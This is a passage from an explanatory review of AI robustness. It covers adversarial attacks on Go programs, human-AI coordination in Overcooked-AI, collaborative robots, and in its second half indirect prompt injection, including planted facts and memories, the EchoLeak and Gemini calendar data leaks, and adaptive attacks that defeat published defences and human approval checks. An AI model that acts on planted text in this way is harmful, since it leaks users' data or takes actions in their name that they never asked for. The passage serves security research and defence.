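KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, and two copies of a strong program would presumably seldom steer a game into such positions. The weakness therefore did not show in its record in normal play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add hand-made positions of this kind to its training. The second was adversarial training over several rounds, with a new attacker for each improved version of the program. For the third, the researchers built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

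Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defence still beat it. They won about nine games in ten against the first defence and about eight in ten against each of the others. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular positions but not to evaluate rings in general.

A Go-playing program should be fairly easy to defend, because the rules never change, an attacker can make only legal moves, and developers can generate as many practice games as their computers allow.

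### Habits that other players do not share

Research on cooperation mostly uses Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game. Two cooks in a small kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. They share the score, normally 20 points per soup. The standard kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so each depends on the other. In Coordination Ring, they walk round a loop and need to agree on a direction.

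Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, takes the fewest resources of any training method. In Coordination Ring, clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, and an agent always goes the same way as its copy, so training doesn't penalise an agent that can only go clockwise. If that agent is paired with a person who goes anticlockwise, the two block each other.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured the cost of such habits. They trained ten agents with each method, changing only the random starting point, and then paired each agent with its own copy or with one of the other nine:

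| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its own copy | Self-play agent with another self-play agent | Varied partners (fictitious co-play), agents from different runs | State blocking, agents from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |

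The self-play agents were all competent and had trained in the same kitchens by the same method, but they lacked a shared way of dividing the work. In another game, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

### Training with varied partners

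Two older studies established the main remedies. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced Overcooked-AI, recorded pairs of people playing it, and trained a program to imitate them. They then trained an agent to cooperate with that program. The agent worked better with people than self-play agents did, because it had trained with a partner that hesitated and made mistakes. The drawback was that the method needed recordings of people playing.

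Strouse, McKee and colleagues removed that need in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents from different starting points and keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent then practises with the whole collection. Its partners vary in habits and skill, so it has to watch what each one is doing. The resulting agents cooperated well with live human players, as Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) recount in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*.

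Knott, Carroll and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) that an average score can hide failures here too. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check each small function separately. Their tests for Overcooked-AI put an agent in an unusual situation, or with an oddly behaved partner, and checked whether it acted reasonably. They used the tests to compare three ways of making agents more robust and found effects that mostly didn't show up in the average score.

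Training with varied partners also differs from the defences in Go because it aims to raise the average score over a range of partners, whereas a defence against an attacker has to improve the worst case. An agent trained with dozens of clumsy but well-meaning cooks has had no practice with one who deliberately sabotages the cooking.

### Experiments with human players

Kang and colleagues found a way to produce variety without building a large collection of partners. Alongside the main agent, they train a second one that does the same task but loses points for coming close to some chosen situation, such as standing in a particular corner:

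adjusted reward = normal reward − α / (distance from the blocked situation + ε)

Here α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second agent has to find a detour, and each blocked situation produces a different one. The main agent plays half its games with copies of itself and half with these partners. As training goes on, the program less often blocks situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because the main agent learns little from a partner that cannot do those things. In Counter Circuit, paired agents from different runs scored 168 if they had trained with the full method, but only 38 if they had trained without the detouring partners.

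Forty people then played 60-second games without knowing which method had produced their partner. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). They also had the fewest collisions with the human player per soup delivered, and the players rated them the smoothest to work with. But the agents had trained in the same kitchens, and the researchers had tuned the method's settings for each environment, so the experiment tested the agents with new partners but not in new kitchens.

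A larger experiment tested an agent that tries to work out what kind of partner it has. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, grouped recorded play into a number of partner types. During a game, the agent gives each type a weight and updates it after every action by the partner:

new weight = (1 − α) × (old weight, increased if the type predicted the action well and reduced if it did not) + α / number of types

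The last term gives every type a small minimum weight, which helps the agent adapt when a person changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, and each action is three times as likely under one as under the other. Without that term, an agent that has seen 100 actions of the first type needs more than 100 of the second before it judges the second type more likely. With α at 0.02, it needs about four. In a test with simulated partners, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game. The version without the minimum weight never adapted to the new partner, and its score dropped in the second half.

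Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, each of whom played four-minute rounds with three agents in one of three kitchens. The game was harder, with two recipes and orders that expired. Teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two, a simpler agent trained with varied partners and one built with an earlier method that generates artificial partners. The researchers left out inactive players and those who failed attention checks. Judging by their statistics, about 86 people remained in the score comparison.

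With simulated partners, the adaptive agent did best in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, it scored 28 and the simpler agent scored 70. Li and colleagues suggest that when each cook has a fixed job, preparing for every kind of partner may interfere with doing that job well.

#### Two papers with the same human scores

Two other 2026 papers, both by Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, each report that a new method improved scores with human players by 22 to 47%. Both methods train an agent that switches between a handful of learned skills. The method in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* rewards the agent for making the skills differ in the actions they produce, while the one in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* rewards it for making each skill consistent across similar partners. Both papers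 compare the new agent with HiPT, an older method of the same general kind.

The human results are the same in every kitchen, apart from rounding:

| Kitchen | HiPT (both papers) | New agent, first paper | New agent, second paper | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 118.18 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 198.18 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 60.0 | 30% |
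| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 62.5 | 56% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 35.0 | 75% |

Two different agents playing with two different groups of people would almost certainly not produce matching scores. The papers do report different scores for the two agents with simulated partners, and their participant numbers differ too. The first describes 30 recruits, 24 of whom completed the experiment, and the second describes 25, of whom 19 completed it. Even so, both papers most likely report the same set of games with people, in which case at least one attributes the scores to the wrong agent. The matching scores should count as one result at most.

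The stated range doesn't match the scores either, which give gains of 30 to 75%. The number of games is also unclear. At 20 points per soup, 65 soups in 11 games give an average of 118.18, but no whole number of soups gives that average over 19 games. With one baseline and so few games, the scores are weak evidence for either method.

### A new partner in a new kitchen

In all these experiments, the agents had practised in the kitchens where they met people. A household robot would have to cope with an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar kitchen at once. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for this combination. Their goal can be written as:

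score to maximise = the average, over partners p and kitchens m, of the score that the agent and p reach together in m

Self-play trains an agent in one kitchen with a copy of itself as its partner. Fictitious co-play varies the partner. Cross-environment cooperation varies the kitchen but keeps the copy as partner, and its developers found in 2025 that this alone helped agents work with people. They had also tried varying both, without good results.

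Zhang and colleagues' method, cross-environment co-play, has two stages. First, several agents learn by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and delivery points in different places. The researchers freeze six of these agents, along with less skilled versions from earlier in their training. In the second stage, a new agent practises with all of them across the generated kitchens while also predicting what the game will look like one step later. A good prediction depends on both how the kitchen works and what the partner is about to do, so this pushes the agent to keep track of its partner.

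#### Separating the two changes

In a simpler game, the researchers could change the partner and the surroundings separately. Two agents had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. When the goals were in new positions, agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play failed. Agents trained with varied surroundings found the new goals but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the surroundings were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and varied surroundings.

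This result suggests that practice with one kind of change gives little protection against the other. However, it comes from a very simple game with artificial partners, and the experiment with people did not separate the two changes.

#### The human experiment

Seventy-three people aged 19 to 72 took part online. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, where they played one short game with each of six agents in random order. Four of the agents had trained in the test kitchen, using methods that vary only the partner. The other two, one trained with cross-environment cooperation and one with the new method, had never trained in that kitchen.

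The new agents still reached a significantly higher average score than each of the others. Participants also rated them more adaptive and less frustrating, and said they got in the way less. The four partner-only agents had the advantage of knowing the kitchen, so the new method's lead would probably be larger in a kitchen unfamiliar to all of them. In 100 additional generated kitchens, where the partners were other agents, the methods trained in a single kitchen hardly worked.

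The comparison with cross-environment cooperation is less clear-cut because the new agents had varied partners, the prediction exercise and a second stage of training, any of which could account for their lead. Removing the prediction exercise clearly lowered scores when agents played with each other, but the researchers did not repeat that test with people.

The variety of the partners probably doesn't fully explain the result either. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the training partners behaved in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identically. Their own partners averaged 0.30 over the five standard kitchens, and partners from a method designed to produce variety averaged 0.43. The new agents did better with the less varied set, which suggests that training with those partners in many kitchens mattered more than adding more kinds of behaviour in one kitchen.

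The agents did adjust to their partners' skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot already held two of its three onions and a nearer pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot, leaving the partner to supply the last one. With a beginner, it walked to the farther pot and completed at least one soup. When the partner was a person, the agent's internal estimate of skill loosely matched the person's self-reported experience with the game.

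A "new kitchen" here is a new arrangement of the same equipment, with the same recipe and rules. Real kitchens differ in far more ways, and Zhang and colleagues say that the range of partners and kitchens in training limits what their agents can do. They did not compare their method with state blocking, which came out earlier the same year.

#### Artificial partners as a stand-in for people

Experiments with people are small, so most of the evidence on cooperation comes from pairing agents with other agents or with programs that imitate people. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their agents with programs trained on only three to five recorded games per kitchen. Ahmad and colleagues note that such programs sometimes get stuck.

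Simmons and colleagues instead give artificial partners some human limits. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The artificial partners respond an average of 140 to 190 milliseconds late and miss small changes in speed or angle. Early results suggest that they play more like people than agents without these limits do. The researchers also plan an experiment with human players to test whether agents' rankings when paired with one another also hold when they are paired with people, which would show how far to trust the tests between agents.

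### Robots that work next to people

The people in Overcooked appear as simple figures on a grid, but a robot relies on cameras, so a change in a person's clothes changes its input. Developers usually collect training data for robot arms with nobody else in view. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of a remotely controlled two-armed robot sharing a table with a person. In some of the 60 tasks, the two worked together on one job. In others, they worked in parallel and had to keep out of each other's way, or the person pointed to what the robot should pick up or where it should go.

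The robot needed more than a person's presence to learn good behaviour. In an early version, the operators stopped the robot's arms when someone reached across, and the trained robot often hit people. After the operators began pulling the arms back instead, the robot learned to retreat. The robot also moved before anyone pointed, until the researchers varied how long people waited before pointing.

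Song and colleagues trained two publicly available models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on these recordings, and tested them on six tasks with 20 trials each. A trial succeeded only if the robot handled the objects correctly, kept to the right order and touched neither the person nor anything they were holding. The results for π0.5, the better of the two, were:

| Change | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
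|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing colours absent from training | All six | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| New people with different body outlines | All six | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| New background | Waste sorting | 65% | 65% |
| New background | Food storage | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Waste sorting | 65% | 65% |

Each six-task average covers 120 trials, and drops of 11 or 12 points are near the limit of what chance alone could produce. Most of the additional failures were errors in handling objects, such as a slipped grip. Yielding to people got only slightly worse. With a familiar person, π0.5 had pulled back in all 92 cases in which someone's arm entered its space. With two people at the table, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 cases. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same moment, which had never occurred in training.

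Following gestures was the exception. Both models misread pointing more often when the person had a different body outline. To avoid an arm, a robot only has to detect that something is approaching, but to follow a gesture it has to work out where a finger is aimed. The people with new outlines were also new to the models and may have pointed differently, so the experiment can't show whether the errors came from their body shape or how they pointed.

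The tests of new backgrounds included only 20 trials before the change and 20 after, so a real loss of 25 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

#### Why other robot models lose so much more

Simulated tests have produced far larger losses. LIBERO is a widely used benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects, and leading models succeed on about 95% of its tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues made modest changes to the scenes, such as moving the camera, the objects or the arm's starting position, or altering the light and background. Success fell to below 30% in the worst cases. Changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position was especially damaging.

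Song and colleagues kept the cameras fixed, started the arms from the same position and returned the objects to almost the same places before every trial. They did this to study how the robot behaved towards people separately from how well it handled objects. Even when they changed the background, the same tabletop stayed in view. Their results do not conflict with LIBERO-Plus, because they did not test the changes that lowered performance most there.

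Training data probably explains part of the difference too. Song and colleagues varied people's clothing within each task and recorded ten people, so a new colour or body was a kind of change already present in the recordings. The models in LIBERO-Plus had learned from demonstrations in much more uniform scenes. The two studies also differ in their models, their tasks and whether the arms were real or simulated, so the evidence cannot show how much each factor contributed. Moving the cameras by a few centimetres in Song and colleagues' set-up would be a more direct test.

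In π0.5's training examples for the food storage task, a person always pointed to the right container, so when the researchers removed the person and gave only a written instruction, the robot waited for a gesture. Adding recordings made without a person to the training data solved this and also raised the success rate when a person was there.

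## Assistants that read untrusted text

The agents in the cooking game had one partner at a time, and the rules limited what that partner could do. An assistant that reads email takes input from anyone who knows the address, and that input is in the same language as its user's instructions. If the assistant can also send messages, edit a calendar or run code, a stranger's text may lead it to do these things in the user's name.

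### How planted text becomes an action

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When someone types a name into a web form, a well-written program stores it as a name, whatever the words are. A language model has no such barrier. The assistant's software combines the developer's rules, the user's request and any fetched documents into one text, and the model generates its response from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are also part of the text, and training produces only a strong tendency to respect them. *SPA* (2026) traces the problem to instructions and data sharing the same natural-language channel.

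Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it much less useful, because people ask assistants to book whatever is on a colleague's list or to follow the steps in a manual. The model therefore has to judge whether the user would want it to act on each instruction, and it can get this wrong.

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message is from a stranger, who advertises a bake sale and asks any AI reading it to set a calendar reminder for Friday to buy lemon cake. The software fetches the message and passes it to the model along with the worker's request. The model writes the summary and also a command to create the reminder. The software carries out the command because it came from the model and the worker has given the assistant access to the calendar. The worker reads a good summary and doesn't learn about the reminder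 until it appears on Friday.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, someone types the instructions into the chatbot. An attacker can also put the instructions in the description of a tool that the assistant may use, which the model reads when it decides what to do.

Models have become better at resisting planted text that bluntly tells them to drop their previous instructions. Agents typically detect and reject such demands, according to *AgentLAB* (2026). This helps less when the planted text doesn't give an order.

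### Planted facts

An attacker can change the facts an assistant works from without changing the user's task. In an example from *SPA*, the assistant takes exactly the steps the user intended, but the money goes to a bank account the attacker chose. A false account number could also fool a human clerk. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works on models but would probably not fool a person who saw the original message.

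An email reaches the model as a record with labelled fields, such as sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, but the stranger controls the body. If part of the body looks like another record, the model may take it for a second email from someone else. In the bake sale example, the stranger's message might contain a fake email from the worker's manager, moving Friday's meeting to another room. When the worker asks whether the manager has written, the assistant reports the fake email. The assistant has done what the worker asked, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none in the message. A conventional program would not mistake the text for a second email, because it recognises a new record only if the layout is exactly right, while a language model accepts an approximate match.

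Choi and colleagues tested six models from 2025 with simple questions about such data, for instance who wrote the first comment. The table gives the share of attacks in which the model returned the planted information:

| Model | Records such as emails, comments and calendar events | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
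| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web figures appear to come from only about 15 attacks per model, judging by the percentages, so the differences between models are rough estimates. The attacker also had to know how the assistant lays out its data, which anyone who can run the assistant on their own computer can usually find out.

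The attacks also worked on real products. A product review could make a browsing agent press "Buy Now" when its user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser were all vulnerable, while ChatGPT Atlas was not, because an attacker could not predict the labels it gives to buttons. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mistook a stranger's comment on a software project for a maintainer's advice and ran the command it recommended. They also approved a malicious code change without reading it, because its description contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code, and they reviewed the harmless change shown in that record instead. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

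In a simulated office with email, banking and travel bookings, an agent based on GPT-5.2 fell for about 53 of 108 planted facts (49.1%). It had no protection beyond the model's own training. The same agent followed planted instructions in only about 2 of 935 cases (0.2%). The gap is probably exaggerated, because the 935 attacks came from a public benchmark that model developers could have prepared for, whereas the 108 were new. A near-zero score against old attacks is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new one designed for it. Still, the comparison shows that learning to refuse planted instructions gave the model little protection against planted facts.

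### False memories

Some assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or how they solved an earlier problem. If planted text gets into these notes, it can affect later tasks unrelated to the original document. The assistant in the bake sale example might record that the worker likes a lemon cake on Fridays, then order one three weeks later when asked to arrange a team lunch. Even if the worker finds the cake odd, they may have deleted the email by then, and nothing in that day's conversation would explain the order.

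The high success rates reported for attacks on memory came from idealised conditions. The number of notes in memory could matter a great deal, because an assistant usually retrieves only the few that seem most relevant to the task. If it retrieves three notes and has only three, it always retrieves a false one among them. If it has 20 genuine notes and one false one, all equally relevant, it retrieves the false note in one task out of seven, alongside genuine notes that may contradict it.

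That is still not very reassuring, because the false note stays in memory. If each retrieval were independent, the chance that the note would be retrieved at least once in 20 such tasks would be about 95%. An attacker who can wait does not need a high success rate per task, although causing a particular action on a particular day would be hard. A test of memory attacks should therefore start with a realistic collection of notes and follow the assistant over many tasks.

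### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a firm's confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can access. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs Aim's demonstration.

An employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search also picked up the attacker's email, which looked like normal business correspondence but contained planted instructions. Copilot followed them and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's app loaded that address automatically, as it would to display a picture, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee saw an answer that didn't mention the email and, at most, what looked like a broken image.

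Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they did have to use Copilot. In most of the earlier cases, including those of the nurses and drivers, the person had at least a moment to reject what the AI offered, but here the data had already leaked by the time the answer appeared on the screen.

The attack got past three safeguards Microsoft already had: a filter for planted instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the app could load content. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since begun to strip certain links and images from incoming messages.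 It also reportedly lets organisations keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This second measure addresses the cause more directly, but Copilot is less useful to a sales department if it cannot read customers' emails.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection led to actual data theft from a production system, though the theft was a demonstration by researchers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was less surprised, since similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products, mostly ones where the victim had to click. He says such theft becomes possible when an assistant can see private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions would stop the theft, but an email assistant needs the first two to do its job, so designers tend to work on the third.

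### The Gemini calendar flaw

It is difficult to close all the routes by which data can leave, because many ordinary functions can serve as one. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described a similar flaw in Google's Gemini that needed no link or image. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the day's events, including the invitation.

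Gemini then created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings in its description. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker could see that event in many companies' calendars. The victim got only a harmless reply that the slot was free, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). The only visible trace was an unexplained event in the victim's calendar. Someone who opened the calendar might have spotted it, but people ask an assistant about their schedule to avoid checking it themselves.

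Miggo says that filters that search for suspicious wording are inadequate because the planted request was something a user might plausibly ask for. Summarising a day's meetings and creating an event are both normal tasks for Gemini, and they were harmful here only because of where the request came from.

Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* (2026), but neither SecurityWeek nor The Hacker News describes what Google changed. Google does not claim to have solved indirect prompt injection in general, and writes in a post about its office software that this isn't the kind of technical problem that one solves and moves on from.

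### What a search of the public web found

Researchers found both of these flaws before any known attacker did. To see what other people were trying, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. The team first looked for typical phrases, such as text addressed to any AI reading the page. Most of the pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection, so Gemini then judged whether each passage fit the page's subject or seemed out of place, and people checked the results.

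Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include certain background, or to recommend their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data or to have an assistant delete the files on its user's computer. These looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

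Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become both more common and more sophisticated. It doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 50 pages to 66 could easily be due to chance, unlike one from 5,000 to 6,600. The comparison also uses only two points three months apart, which is little evidence of a trend.

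The lack of sophisticated attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for well-known phrases tends to find unsophisticated attacks. Google acknowledges that its method can miss unusual wording and that the archive leaves out most social media. The archive also contains no private email or calendar invitations, the routes used in EchoLeak and the Gemini flaw. An attacker who wants a particular company's documents has little reason to put the attack on a public web page.

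### What the person can catch

Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky, so in principle the user can stop a hijacked assistant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests.

That figure alone does not show that they are careless, because most requests are for routine, safe commands, and someone who read every one carefully might approve nearly all of them. As with reliance in general, the important measure is how often people approve the bad ones. To measure this, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%,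 rejected it. In the joint-accuracy formula, this makes r0 about 0.86, higher than in any of the experiments with nurses or doctors for which r0 can be estimated.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic interprets this as people getting worse over time. But part of the difference could arise because testers who approve requests without reading them get through more requests, and so make up more of the late group.

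Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer at work may be more careful. On the other hand, the command was plainly dangerous, while an attacker would try to make it look routine. The experiment also didn't include a hijacked assistant giving plausible reasons for its actions.

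A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

#### When the request itself misleads

Even an attentive user can approve an attack if the confirmation request omits the details needed to recognize it. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but its message stated only that the agent intended to click an element of the page. Because the message did not identify the element or give a reason for the click, a request to click "Buy Now" looked the same as a request to click "Next Page".

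The three coding agents did better in this respect, because they asked before running any command and gave their reasons. But the reasons were based on the planted facts. The agent had wrongly concluded from the stranger's comment that a maintainer had recommended the fix, and it told the user so. Choi and colleagues think users would probably approve the command. They infer this from what appears on the screen and did not test it with users, but it fits the finding that people trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones when both came with a good explanation.

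A warning can mislead in the same way. When the researchers added a second AI to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, it referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person and let the other 94 through. For 13 of the 14, the reason it gave was unrelated to the planted data. A reviewer who checked that reason and found nothing wrong might well let the action proceed.

Approving a request can be a mistake even when the request is accurate. A flaw in Cursor, another programming tool, let planted text change hidden settings that other programs rely on. A normally harmless command that the user had good reason to approve could then run the attacker's code, the security company Pillar Security told The Hacker News.

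People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections presumably concern how to do the work rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan made before the assistant opens any documents could reveal a later action that isn't part of it, such as creating a calendar reminder while summarizing email. It wouldn't reveal a planted fact, such as a false account number on an invoice, because paying the invoice was already in the plan.

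The user has to look at the original to catch that. Unlike a radiologist looking at a forged mammogram, a developer who opens the project's web page can see that a stranger wrote the comment. Choi and colleagues accept that checking a code change outside the agent could reveal the attack, but object that this defeats the purpose of having an agent review it. One look at the source may be worth the time for a large payment or a change to important software. An assistant could make this easier by showing the sender or account number supplied by the mail service or bank next to the model's description of what it is about to do.

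## Defences against prompt injection under adaptive attack

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when the assistant requested approval, and some attacks succeed without any such request. Developers therefore also try to stop planted text before it leads to an action. They train the model to ignore it, add a separate program that looks for it, or limit what the assistant can do after reading it. Many of these defences have near-perfect published scores, but often against attacks written before the defence existed.

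### How AgentDojo tests a defence

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common test that simulates four workplaces: an office, a bank, a travel agency and a team chat. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The test pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace, so the office's 40 tasks and six goals give 240 cases, and the four workplaces together give 629. By 2026 the test had over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

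In each case, the planted text sits where a stranger could have put it, such as the body of an email. When the assistant finishes, a short program checks whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that takes over the assistant might take over the judge too.

The main measure is the attack success rate, here the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. It means little without the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completes, since an assistant that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. In 2024, weaker models looked safer partly because they often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the planted text had diverted them.

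### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often an injection succeeds. A generic planted message worked on GPT-4o in 45.8% of AgentDojo's cases, but the rate fell to 23.7% when the message called the assistant by the name of a different model. A test set that uses the name of last year's model could therefore roughly halve the measured success rate against this year's, although an attacker could correct the name in seconds.

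A defence tuned on a public test set may also work only against the attacks in it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, but many later papers tested their defences on existing attacks.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs inputs against a particular defence and revises them until they work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, mostly used automated attackers that proposed a text, scored the result and tried again. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

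Ten of the defences were tested against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
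| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | 100% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. With AgentDojo's standard attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The other two defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Adapted attacks beat them in at least 98% of cases.

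People did even better than the programs. On a selection of scenarios, one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants broke every one. (That 100% counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded, so it doesn't describe a typical attacker.)

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks and models. Some attackers also had unusual advantages. Against the detectors, for example, the attacking program saw the detector's confidence after each attempt, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no response. But an attacker can often practise on their own copy of the same product, and the MELON result suggests that not knowing the defence hinders an attacker only modestly.

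### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 10%, a defence would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.1%.

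Real attempts are not independent, since some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of an assistant's tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half works 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task now succeed only 43% of the time. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show the same pattern:

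| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

(The 63% here matches the earlier one by coincidence.)

The same success rate per attempt can therefore correspond to very different risks. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacking program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. About 1% of the attacks succeeded, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. That result could mean that every attempt succeeded in about 1% of the environments and none did elsewhere, or that about one attempt succeeded in every environment. A buyer would need to know both the rate per attempt and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

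What counts as an attempt also varies in practice. A hundred emails to one company are a hundred attempts, but someone may well notice them. An attacker who sends one email to each of a hundred companies is harder to notice, but if the companies all use the same assistant, the same text will tend to work on many of them or on hardly any.

### Training the model to ignore planted text

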